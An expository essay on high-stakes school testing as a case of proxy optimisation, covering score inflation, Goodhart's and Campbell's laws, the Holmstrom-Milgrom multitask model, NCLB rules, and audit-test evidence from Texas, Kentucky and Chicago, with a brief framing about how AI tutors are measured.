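# High-Stakes School Testing as Proxy Optimisation, and What It Predicts for AI Tutors

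## Test scores as a stand-in for learning

High-stakes testing means rewarding or penalising schools, teachers or students according to results in standardised tests. From the 1990s, governments in the United States, England and several other countries used it to push schools to improve. They published each school's results, paid bonuses for good ones, and sometimes replaced the staff of schools that did badly. The test score served as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal, which was learning. Scores mostly rose, partly because students learned more and partly because schools taught to the test, cut untested subjects, kept weak students out of the count and, in some places, changed students' answers.

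An AI tutor is software, built on a language model, that helps a student learn through dialogue. Its makers, like a ministry of education, cannot observe learning directly, so they judge the software, and sometimes train it, by things they can count, such as test marks, minutes of use, return visits and approval ratings. Schools offer several decades of evidence about what happens when people work hard to raise such a number. The comparison will not hold everywhere, partly because an AI tutor, unlike a teacher, has no salary at stake.

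Complaints about the practice are much older than the 1990s. Nichols and Berliner, in *A Short History of High-Stakes Testing*, quote a schoolmaster who objected in 1887 that paying teachers by their students' scores would make each one "a machine for producing these results". For most of the twentieth century, though, American achievement tests had few consequences. A school might use them to place a child in a remedial class, but it rarely held a child back or dismissed a teacher because of them. States first raised the stakes for students, with minimum-competency tests that they had to pass to get a diploma. Politicians began to attach consequences for schools after *A Nation at Risk*, a 1983 report that tied the country's economic security to its schools. Nichols and Berliner, who firmly oppose high-stakes testing, think the alarm in that report was largely a myth.

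### A test as a sample

*Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008), an introduction to testing, gives the example of a magazine that wants to hire interns with large vocabularies. A typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to a retelling of the example in Education Week (2008), and a practical test has room for perhaps 40. The 11,000 words are the domain, meaning all the knowledge the magazine cares about, and the 40 are a sample from it.

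The sample works if the editor picks words of middling difficulty, such as "feckless", because words that everybody or nobody knows don't show who knows more. Swapping "feckless" for "parsimonious" would leave the average score unchanged but move some individuals' scores up or down a little. Testers call this variation measurement error, and they call a test with little of it reliable. Validity is different, and Koretz insists that it is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test. A good final exam in statistics supports conclusions about how well a student knows statistics, but much weaker ones about the student's mathematics in general.

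Suppose somebody gets hold of the list and teaches every applicant the 40 words just before the test. Nearly everyone scores well. The words were well chosen and the applicants do know them, but their scores are no longer evidence that they know the other 10,960. Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in mastery of the domain.

In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll, which also relies on a small sample and is usually good enough. A poll works because the candidates don't know which thousand people the pollster will call. If they did, and spent the whole campaign on those thousand, even a well-designed poll would give the wrong result. Teachers often know roughly what will be on the test, and once their jobs depend on the scores, they have a reason to use that knowledge. The sample can also be very small.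 In 2018, Massachusetts used a 42-item test to decide whether tenth-graders knew enough mathematics for a diploma.

*Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that aligning tests with the official curriculum is not enough to solve the problem, though policymakers have often hoped it would make teaching to the test the same as teaching the curriculum. An aligned test still leaves out most of the curriculum, and a school can neglect what it leaves out.

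### The arithmetic of inflation

A hypothetical example shows how far test scores can diverge from learning. A domain has 100 equally important skills, and its test covers the same 40 every year. At first, students have mastered 50% of each skill, so their test score and their mastery of the whole domain are both 50%.

Then the stakes go up, and teachers move their effort to the 40 tested skills. Mastery of those skills rises to 80%, while mastery of the other 60 falls to 20%. The score is now 80, but true mastery is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44. Students know less than they did before the reform, so all 30 points of the reported gain are inflation.

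Suppose teachers instead put extra effort into the tested skills and teach the rest as before. Tested skills again reach 80%, untested ones stay at 50%, and the score is again 80. True mastery is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62, a real gain of 12 points. The score is inflated by 18 points.

An education minister would see the same score in both cases. If *c* is the share of the domain that the test covers, and *T* and *U* are mastery of the tested and untested skills, then the score is *T*, true mastery is *cT* + (1 − *c*)*U*, and the gap between them is (1 − *c*)(*T* − *U*). The gap is 36 points in the first case and 18 in the second. A broader test narrows it, and so does varying the questions enough that teachers can't predict them. An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean that students are worse off. With tested skills at 80%, overall mastery still rises as long as untested skills stay above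 30%, even though the published score greatly overstates the improvement.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two maxims from the mid-1970s describe this sort of failure, and people often treat them as one. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, stated the narrower one at a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. He said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* reports that he considered this a throwaway remark in a paper on monetary targets. For example, suppose a government noticed that wedding rings sold well in the years before many births, and restricted ring sales to slow population growth. Couples would marry without rings, and ring sales would stop predicting births.

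FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces the law's best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", not to Goodhart but to Strathern in 1997, who was writing about examination performance. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write that later writers have stretched the term until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and that Campbell's law arguably has scholarly priority.

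Test scores predict whether students go to college and how much they later earn. Goldhaber, in *A Gloomy Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, gives this as a reason for using scores to hold schools to account. But Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that the correlation will stay as strong once schools aim to raise scores.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, published the other maxim in 1976 in an article on how to evaluate social programmes. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt the indicator, and the more its use will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was meant to track. The second of these effects goes beyond Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, alexwlchan writes that Goodhart "describes the value of a measure", while Campbell is concerned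 with the social pressure a measure creates. In both versions of the 100-skill example the score has stopped tracking mastery, as Goodhart's law would predict, but the pressure has also made the schooling worse only in the version where mastery fell to 44.

Campbell had achievement tests specifically in mind. The article's clearest case was an experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and based the payment on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They said in their defence that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, which was literally true. Campbell also passed on rumours of subtler methods elsewhere. Some programmes were said to give the opening test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Others were said to admit only the lowest scorers,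 some of whom had just had a bad day and would do better next time regardless of the teaching.

Campbell thought tests might well be valuable indicators of achievement where teachers were teaching normally and aiming at general competence, but that scores lost that value and distorted teaching when they became its goal. Campbell admitted that the evidence for the law was mostly anecdotal. The article proposed two institutional remedies, which were to use outside evaluators with no interest in the result and to replace the single indicator with several imperfect ones. Campbell also wanted researchers to evaluate policies but refuse to evaluate individuals, including students.

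Both sides of the American argument have therefore been able to cite the article in their favour. The Fordham Institute, which favours accountability, reads Campbell as saying that measurement is essential and that officials can limit the distortion. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Campbell’s Law is like Campbell’s Soup* (2013) argues that ordinary classroom grades are corruptible too. Students cheat on coursework, and most teachers in surveys report pressure to give high grades to students who have not earned them, so abolishing external tests would not abolish the problem. That seems right, but Campbell's law predicts more corruption when a measure has greater consequences, and a course grade does not usually decide whether a school stays open.

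### Paying for one task out of several

Campbell gave examples but no mathematical model. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) provided one in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introducing it with the dispute over paying American teachers by test scores. In economics, a principal wants work done and an agent does it. Earlier models mostly gave the agent a single task, so the main drawback of a strong bonus was risk, because a noisy measure of performance makes the agent's income depend partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, so a bonus also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

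Take a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. Effort has a personal cost to the teacher. The school authority pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate α on the test result. The teacher adds effort to basic skills until the next bit costs as much as the bonus it brings in. On thinking skills the teacher does only what he or she would do unpaid. Knowing this, the authority picks the rate that gives the largest total of educational value, minus the cost of the teacher's effort, minus the cost of the risk. The answer is

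α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of effort becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other. r is how much the teacher dislikes risk, and σ² is the noise in the test.

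The numerator is the value of basic skills minus the value of the thinking skills that the bonus crowds out. If both are worth 1 and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the numerator drops from 1 to 0.5. If thinking skills are worth 2, it drops to zero, and the authority should pay no bonus, however accurate the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same result when the teacher has one pool of time and every hour spent on one task is taken from the other. In a related case, they assume that the work is worthless if the agent entirely neglects the unmeasured part. Any bonus on the measured part then causes that neglect, so a fixed wage is best even for an agent who doesn't mind risk.

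The model's result depends largely on two assumptions. One is that teachers on a fixed wage do a reasonable amount of work anyway, because they like it up to a point. Reformers doubted this of some teachers, with reason. Goldhaber quotes Koretz conceding that most districts had no effective accountability for teachers once they had tenure. The other assumption is that the two kinds of teaching compete, though the mathematics doesn't establish whether they do in schools. If good teaching of fractions makes it easier to teach reasoning, C₁₂ is negative, the subtraction becomes an addition, and the optimal bonus is larger.

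Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), added the case of manipulation. In this case, the measure responds equally to useful work and to some worthless activity, such as changing students' answers, so a stronger bonus increases both. Holmström also advised that an employer can encourage unmeasured work by finding some measure for it, even a poor one, or by weakening the reward for the measured work. The employer can also split the job, so that one teacher handles the easily tested skills under strong incentives and another teaches everything else without being held accountable for narrow test results.

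### The rules of No Child Left Behind

The United States, by contrast, put heavy pressure on two tested subjects. The No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB; U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107-110*, 2002) applied to every state that took federal money for disadvantaged students. By 2005–06 these states had to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8, and at least once in grades 10 to 12. By 2007–08 they also had to test science at three points in a child's schooling. The states wrote their own tests and chose their own cut scores, the marks at which a student counted as "proficient".

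A school made "adequate yearly progress" if the percentage of its students above that cut score met the state's target for the year in both reading and mathematics. The whole student body had to meet the targets, and so did each subgroup large enough to count: poor students, students with disabilities, students with limited English, and each major racial and ethnic group. A school with five such subgroups had twelve proficiency targets, and missing any of them meant it had not made adequate yearly progress. The targets had to rise in equal steps until they required every student to be proficient, no later than 2014, twelve years after the 2001–02 school year.

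If a group fell short of the target, the school could still pass under a rule known as "safe harbor". The share of that group below proficient had to have shrunk by a tenth in a year, and the group had to have improved on another indicator, such as graduation. The Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)* gives an example with a target of 65%. If 30% of a group were proficient, 70% were not, and cutting that 70% by a tenth meant reaching 37% proficient the next year.

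The law was written with at least one kind of manipulation in mind. It required at least 95% of the students in each group to take the test, partly so that schools would gain less from discouraging those likely to do badly.

Penalties grew with each further year of missed targets. Federal law imposed them only on schools that received the money for disadvantaged students.

| Missed years | What the district had to do |
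|---|---|
| 2 | Name the school for improvement and let its students transfer to another public school |
| 3 | Offer extra tutoring as well |
| 4 | Take corrective action, such as replacing staff, bringing in a new curriculum or lengthening the school day |
| 5 | Plan to restructure the school, for example as a charter school, with mostly new staff or under outside management |

A school misses a target of 100% if even one student does badly on the day of the test, and several states made the target harder to reach by postponing most of the required improvement to the last years. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 35% of public schools missed their targets in 2007–08, with a range from 7% in one state to 80% in another. Three years before the deadline, a spokesman for the federal education department told Education Week (2011) that "the law is broken", and Congress replaced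 it in 2015.

### What a school can do about its score

Koretz lists seven ways a principal could respond to that table. The reformers wanted three of them: teaching more effectively, spending more time teaching, and working harder. Within reason, all three produce learning that would show up on any test of the subject and outside school.

Reallocation means moving lessons, homework or the best teachers towards what the test covers. A school might take time from history for reading, or from one part of mathematics for another. Whether this helps depends on what the school gives up. A state may want more algebra for students who are weak in it, but if the neglected material also matters, scores inflate as in the 100-skill example. Koretz counts alignment as reallocation.

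Coaching focuses on details of the test itself. Spending a few minutes on how to fill in an answer sheet does no harm and can make a young child's score more accurate. Training students to eliminate wrong options on multiple-choice questions is more doubtful, because equations outside school don't come with a list of possible answers. Students do learn the tested material under reallocation, but coaching can make scores overstate how well they know even that material.

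A school can also try to raise its pass rate instead of improving its teaching. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* mentions manipulating which students sit the test and giving extra attention to "bubble students", those just below the cut score. NCLB's rules made the second tactic attractive because lifting a child from just under the cut score to just over it raised the school's pass rate, while the same improvement in a very weak or very strong student did not. States could also raise pass rates by setting the cut score low, and Nichols and Berliner say that many apparently did.

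Cheating is the extreme case. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide basic-skills test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

The score alone cannot show which of these responses produced a gain. To find out, researchers use an audit test, a second test of the same domain with no stakes attached. In the United States this is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students. The Congressional Research Service's *K-12 Education* notes that NCLB required every state to take part in the NAEP reading and mathematics tests every two years. The law therefore also provided a way to check gains on the states' own tests.

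Tests use different scales, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of students score within one SD of the average. A gain of 20 points on a test with an SD of 100 and 2 points on a test with an SD of 10 are both 0.2 SD, enough to move an average student ahead of about 8% more students. If a state's scores rise by 0.5 SD on its own test but only 0.1 SD on NAEP, most of the improvement did not carry over to NAEP. Score inflation is the most likely explanation, though some of the gap may arise because the two tests cover somewhat different material or because students try less hard when nothing depends on the result.

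## Texas and Kentucky: state test scores that outran other tests

If students have become better readers, they should do better on any reasonable reading test, including one their teachers never prepared them for. Researchers have used audit tests, which rely on this principle, to check reported gains in Kentucky, Texas and elsewhere.

An accountability test has to be checked for validity after stakes are attached, because stakes change how teachers prepare students. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a handbook chapter for testing specialists, accept Koretz's argument that evidence of validity from low-stakes conditions is inadequate for such a test.

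### An old test brought back

For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues ran an early audit in a large, poor urban school district that they agreed not to name. Many other districts had refused to take part because of the political risk, and one pulled out a few weeks before the testing.

The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a different one from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. They reported results as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the level of an average American student in the seventh month of third grade, which is about when the district tested. The table shows the median school's score.

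| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, the median score fell to 3.7 when the new test was introduced in 1987, then recovered as the schools got better at that test. But on the old test, the third-graders of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986, even though the published results suggested that the schools had made up the loss.

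The 1990 columns are not quite comparable, because the publisher of the new test based its averages on a more recent and higher-scoring national sample. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median school's mathematics score on the old test was 3.7, six months below its score on the new one. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test, and one scored more than three years lower.

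About 750 students took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median student was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and the 51st on the old one. In vocabulary, the figures were 48th and 35th. In reading, they were 42nd and 38th, which is weaker evidence of false gains, but reading scores on the new test had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little recent gain that could have been false.

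To check whether low motivation had reduced scores on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave between 130 and 140 students a parallel form of the new test, with the same format and content but different questions, a few weeks after the district's own testing. Their scores were within one month, or two percentile points, of their official results. Low motivation and memorising particular questions therefore probably explain little of the gap, though practice from taking a similar test twice may have hidden a small effect of either.

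The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as the new test but included other formats, such as open-ended questions. Unfamiliar formats could lower scores anywhere, so they used students in two other districts to put the tests on a common scale. The district's students still scored lower on the researchers' test than on the new test, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading. The student population had not changed enough to explain the results, since the average school's minority enrolment had hardly moved. Koretz and colleagues concluded that teachers must have been focusing on content specific to the district's test, though in this paper they inferred this from the scores and did not observe any lessons.

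### Kentucky's different kind of test

Many reformers blamed multiple-choice questions and thought teachers could safely teach to a better test. In the 1990s, Kentucky tried one called the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which relied heavily on "performance assessment", meaning tasks other than multiple-choice questions. The state paid schools whose scores improved and planned sanctions for those whose scores did not. White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* that by late 1997 scores had risen in every subject, most in reading and mathematics.

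*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), a RAND study by Koretz and Barron, examined how much of this improvement was real. The clearest discrepancy was in fourth-grade reading. Koretz told Education Week that scores rose sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, and he called the gains on the state test "bogus". Scores were inflated even though KIRIS was a more demanding kind of test.

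For *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers across Kentucky about what had caused the first score gains in their schools. The teachers gave far more credit to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. They also reported broad changes in how they taught, and most principals thought the programme's benefits at least balanced its burdens.

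Kentucky's fourth-graders scored higher on NAEP reading in 1998 than in 1994, but critics wondered whether the state had raised its average by leaving out more students with disabilities. A federally funded researcher checked this by comparing the excluded students with similar students who had taken the state's own reading test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the gain remained the same size after this check. Reading scores also rose nationally over the same period, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from Kentucky's reforms.

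### The "Texas miracle"

Texas introduced the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) in 1990 and by 1994 was giving it in reading and mathematics in most grades from 3 to 10. Students had to pass it to graduate from high school. The scores also affected teachers' and principals' evaluations, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly, especially among black and Hispanic students, that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

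Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, checked scores on the state test, TAAS, against NAEP, a national test. Teachers gave TAAS to their own students, whereas trained outsiders ran NAEP. Each student answered only a sample of NAEP's questions, so the test could cover much more of each subject. Because NAEP produced no scores for individual schools, no school could improve its standing by preparing for it.

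Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD, depending on the racial group, with white students gaining least. On NAEP, white students gained 0.13 SD and students of colour 0.15 SD. The NAEP gain was about two-fifths of the TAAS gain for white students, and closer to a third for the group that had improved most on TAAS. NAEP reading scores also rose across the country. White students in Texas gained 0.08 SD more than white students nationally, and students of colour gained no more than their counterparts elsewhere.

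In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. TAAS scores rose even more, though Klein and colleagues had to measure that rise from 1994 to 1998 because of the testing schedules. In eighth-grade mathematics, the NAEP gain was only slightly above the national one, but the TAAS gain was very large.

They also compared the fourth-graders of 1992 with the eighth-graders of 1996, who were roughly the same group of children. In Texas, white students' average NAEP mathematics score was 56 points higher in eighth grade than in fourth, compared with 54 points nationally. The difference for black students was 50 points both in Texas and nationally, and for Hispanic students it was 47 points in Texas and 49 nationally.

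NAEP and the state's TAAS differed most on racial gaps. In 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas were on average one standard deviation ahead of black fourth-graders in NAEP reading, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk substantially, and the state's education commissioner publicly celebrated progress in closing it.

TAAS may have been too easy to show how far ahead the strongest students were, which would have made the gap look smaller than it was. But this ceiling would also have held down the overall gain on TAAS, so a harder state test might have diverged from NAEP even more.

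A separate project in 20 Texas elementary schools had made the researchers suspicious of TAAS. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth-graders there took TAAS and, a few weeks later, a multiple-choice science test, an open-ended mathematics test and a science test in which they carried out experiments. Students who did well on one test tended to do well on the others. For example, the correlation between TAAS mathematics and the open-ended mathematics test was 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

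School averages on different tests usually correlate more closely than individual scores, because students' good and bad days cancel out. Among the three extra tests, the correlations between school averages were high, at 0.71 to 0.88. But the correlation between TAAS mathematics and the open-ended mathematics test fell to 0.02, so a school's TAAS average gave almost no indication of how its students would do on the other test. One possible reason is that schools differed greatly in how much they prepared students for TAAS.

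TAAS averages were also almost unrelated to poverty in these schools, while averages on the other tests were much lower in poorer schools. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that 20 schools not chosen to represent the state can produce strange patterns by chance, and that across all Texas schools TAAS scores did fall as poverty rose. The poverty result therefore does not hold statewide. The lack of correlation between TAAS and the other tests cannot be checked in the same way, because the rest of the state did not take those tests. But even in a random sample of 20 schools, a correlation of 0.02 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from these schools, and the statewide comparison with NAEP is much better evidence.

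### How teaching can raise one score and not the other

Klein and colleagues did not know why the scores diverged, but they thought narrow test preparation was a plausible explanation. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's version had similar content, wording and graphics. Some schools hired contractors to help students or teachers prepare. Teachers in low-scoring schools reported more test preparation than teachers in other schools, which might help explain why black and Hispanic students gained so much more on TAAS than on NAEP.

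Some teaching aimed at a test is useful. Suppose a state's curriculum includes the angles of polygons, and a school that used to neglect the topic starts teaching it properly. Its lessons now match the curriculum more closely, and its students should do better on any test with questions about polygons. If the state test has more of these questions than NAEP, the state score will rise faster, even though the learning is real.

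Another school might move teaching time from statistics, which its state test rarely covers, to polygons. On an audit test that includes statistics, lower scores on that topic would offset some of the gain on polygons.

Coaching can exploit details that have nothing to do with the curriculum. Koretz's book *The Testing Charade* describes a teacher who noticed that the state's question writers always happened to use regular polygons, which have equal sides and equal angles. Students who had practised only on regular polygons could get all these questions right and still be baffled by an irregular one. Phelps quotes the story in *Dan Koretz's Big Con* (2017), a hostile review of the book, and replies that good question writers are not so predictable.

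Some state tests were predictable. *The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) examined two states' tests for features that could allow inflation. *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) looked at individual questions from three states and found that a few curriculum standards accounted for a large share of the marks, while the tests consistently left out others. Students did better on questions about the standards that had featured heavily in earlier years. This is consistent with teachers having noticed the pattern, although they might have emphasised those standards anyway.

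*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) used results from individual TAAS and NAEP questions to examine why Texas scores rose faster on TAAS than on NAEP. Some obvious differences between the tests did not explain the gap, including NAEP's open-response questions and the use of calculators and rulers. In fourth grade, differences in the broader mix of skills and question formats did explain it, which is consistent with either useful alignment or narrow preparation. In eighth grade, they did not, so differences in what the tests covered can't account for all of the gap.

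New York later had a similar problem. An analysis Koretz did for the state's education department suggested that between 2007 and 2009, students who had not learned much seemed to have learned a lot. Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards* reports that Koretz named two possible causes, score inflation and a technical scoring error connected with a state law. Scores can therefore rise misleadingly for reasons unrelated to teachers.

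### Is NAEP a fair check?

Education Next finds it unsurprising that students improved more on a test that followed their state's curriculum than on a general one. Klein and colleagues accept that a divergence does not prove NAEP right and the state test wrong, but they doubt that reading and mathematics in Texas can differ enough from the rest of the country to explain a discrepancy this large. A state that reports large gains in "reading" also presumably wants parents to believe that their children can read better in general. The curriculum objection is much weaker against the 1991 study, because the district had itself used the audit test only four years earlier, and the researchers wrote another test to match the content of the test that replaced it.

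Students have less reason to try hard on NAEP than on TAAS, which probably lowers their NAEP scores, but it should lower them by a similar amount each year and so not affect the trend. Comparing trends on the two tests would be misleading if students had begun to try harder on TAAS as its consequences became clear, because some of the TAAS gain would then have come from effort, not from teaching to the test. That part of the gain would still be score inflation, since the students would know no more than before.

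Another RAND study, published earlier in 2000 by David Grissmer and colleagues, was more favourable to Texas. It compared states' NAEP results and found that Texas did well after adjusting for students' backgrounds. Klein and colleagues published their paper two weeks before that year's presidential election, in which the governor of Texas, George W. Bush, was a candidate, and many people thought it contradicted the earlier study. Grissmer and colleagues used all seven state NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996, while Klein and colleagues used fewer tests, included results from 1998 and did not adjust for background. According to Education Next, neither study stood up to much scrutiny.

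The disagreement matters much more for whether Texas's schools were improving unusually fast than for whether the state's test scores were inflated. Grissmer and colleagues measured Texas's success on NAEP, and a state can outperform others on NAEP while its own test greatly overstates the improvement. Both teams' results support real progress in fourth-grade mathematics, though Klein and colleagues warned that even the NAEP gains might be slightly too large because Texas was excluding more students with disabilities from the test.

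### Stakes or lax security?

Richard Phelps, a specialist who has worked in test development, agrees that score inflation is real and common but denies that high stakes cause it. His argument starts with John Cannell, a doctor who found in the 1980s that every state using nationally normed tests claimed to be above the national average. According to Phelps, all but one of the inflated tests in Cannell's findings had no stakes. Schools reused the same test papers every year, teachers could study them beforehand, and administrators took credit for the results. Phelps therefore blames lax security, which he says also affected the inflated high-stakes tests in Koretz's research.

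Phelps's *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010) adds that the evidence against high stakes is thin and includes a study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. That complaint about the 1991 study is reasonable, since nobody else can repeat it. Phelps also says the district's test had no real stakes. Koretz and colleagues wrote only that people perceived the test as high-stakes, and the consequence they described was that the district published each school's scores.

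However, the results on the parallel form are a problem for Phelps's explanation. If teachers had seen the questions in advance or helped students during the official test, scores should have dropped on this version, which had different questions and was given by the researchers themselves, but they barely changed. Scores did drop on a test from another series, which suggests that the students had learned to handle a particular kind of test. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented that. The samples were small, but this is the most direct evidence on Phelps's explanation.

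Texas also wrote new questions each year, so reused test papers can't explain its results. But teachers gave TAAS to their own students, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cheating in the state, which may account for some of the gain.

Cannell's findings show that scores can become inflated without formal penalties. But by Phelps's own account, administrators used the scores to advertise their success, so high scores still brought a reward. I think calling such a test "no-stakes" stretches the term.

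Phelps also objects that state tests are not samples, because they include at least one question on every curriculum standard and so cover the whole domain. But one question about polygons is still a sample of the many possible questions about them. Phelps also argues, in Nonpartisan Education Review, that coaching has only modest effects in experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that test-taking tricks alone produced the largest gaps, but it is weaker evidence about schools that spend months of ordinary lessons on the tested material. Phelps recommends outside supervision and frequent changes of questions, which would help under either explanation, provided that the new questions are not just the old ones with different numbers.

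### The size of the gap since then

Texas and Kentucky were conspicuous cases, so their results may exaggerate the usual problem. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives a much broader estimate, based on reading and mathematics tests across the country between 2009 and 2024. On average, scores on states' own tests rose by about 0.05 SD more than NAEP scores every two years. Earlier studies put the figure at 0.08 SD, both for four states in the 1990s and for 26 states between 2003 and 2005. In Texas, the discrepancy in fourth-grade reading works out at roughly 0.09 to 0.17 SD every two years.

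A gap of 0.05 SD over two years would grow to 0.25 SD over a decade if it continued at the same rate, but states rarely keep the same test that long. More than a third of the two-year comparisons in the data were unusable because a state had changed its test or cut scores, or because there was too little information to rule this out. Theories of score inflation predict that the gap should be widest in the first years of a new test, while teachers are learning what to expect from it.

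The gap is consistent both with inflation and with students learning things that their state emphasises and NAEP does not, as Reardon and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper. They also estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the true changes on state tests and on NAEP. States whose own scores rose most also tended to improve more on NAEP, though the improvement looked larger on their own tests.

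## Chicago: effort moved to students near the pass mark, and some teachers cheated

A statewide average can show that scores rose faster on one test than on another, but not which students gained or what their schools did to raise them. Chicago's public schools kept students' test results from year to year, including their answer to every question. Economists used these records to study the city's schools during two reforms, a local one in 1996 and the No Child Left Behind Act in 2002.

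### Probation for schools, repeated grades for students

Chicago was the first large American city to adopt high-stakes testing. It based its 1996 policy on a commercial multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which it had given for years with few consequences. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its students scored at or above the national norm in reading. If the school then failed to improve, the city could dismiss or reassign its staff. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 students went on probation. The city did not dismiss or reassign the staff of any elementary school under this policy in the next few years, but Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that by 1997 staff in the schools on probation were extremely worried about their jobs.

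Students had a stake in the tests too, because those in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics, roughly the 20th percentile nationally, to move up a grade. Students who fell short went to six weeks of summer school and retook the test. In 1997, nearly half of the third-graders covered by the policy failed on the first attempt. About two-thirds of the students who failed in May passed in August, and schools held back most of the rest, including roughly 20% of third-graders.

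### What rose and what didn't

The policy covered the whole city at once, so Chicago had no unaffected schools for comparison. Jacob dealt with this problem in two ways in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. The first was to use the results from 1993 to 1996 to predict how later students would have scored without the policy, given their backgrounds, their own scores from three years earlier and the existing trend. Using more recent scores would have hidden part of the effect, since the policy might already have raised them.

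Jacob also compared Chicago with Cincinnati, Gary, Indianapolis, Milwaukee and St. Louis, none of which had a similar policy. The comparison helped account for national changes, such as the booming economy, that might have raised scores everywhere. Chicago's results moved closely with those of the other cities until 1996, then improved relative to them.

By 2000, Chicago's students scored about 0.30 SD above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 SD above it in reading. Comparing Chicago with other cities gave slightly larger effects, about 0.35 and 0.25 SD. Some versions of the Iowa test may have been easier than others, so Jacob also compared eighth-graders who took the same version in different years. This reduced the estimated gain for 1998 from 0.31 to 0.22 SD in mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.14 SD in reading, which is still substantial. For comparison, cutting classes from 22 students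 to 15 in a Tennessee experiment raised achievement by about 0.20 SD. Jacob put the cost of Chicago's policy at $447 per student a year, compared with about $3,500 for the smaller classes.

Results on the state's own test were much less favourable. This test was also timed and multiple-choice, but it put somewhat more emphasis on problem-solving. Chicago was already catching up with other poor urban districts in Illinois on it before 1996, and afterwards its third and sixth graders continued to do so at about the same pace. After accounting for earlier trends, Jacob found that the policy's effect on state scores was, if anything, slightly negative.

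The state test was an imperfect audit test because it had some stakes of its own. Newspapers used it to compare schools, and from 1995 the state used it to put weak schools on a watch list. Chicago's schools may have been preparing for it before they turned to the Iowa test. If so, some of the earlier improvement on the state test was also inflated, and the later comparison makes the 1996 policy look worse than it was.

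Results on individual questions help explain the difference between the tests. Between the mid-1990s and 1998, the share of students answering correctly rose by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic mathematical skills, but by only 1.7 points on more complex ones. It rose by 5.7 points for calculations with fractions and hardly at all for questions on strategies for solving word problems. Students who can add fractions have learned something useful, so at least part of the gain was real. But the Iowa test contained a lot of calculation, so a parent who took the overall score as a measure of mathematical ability would have overestimated the progress.

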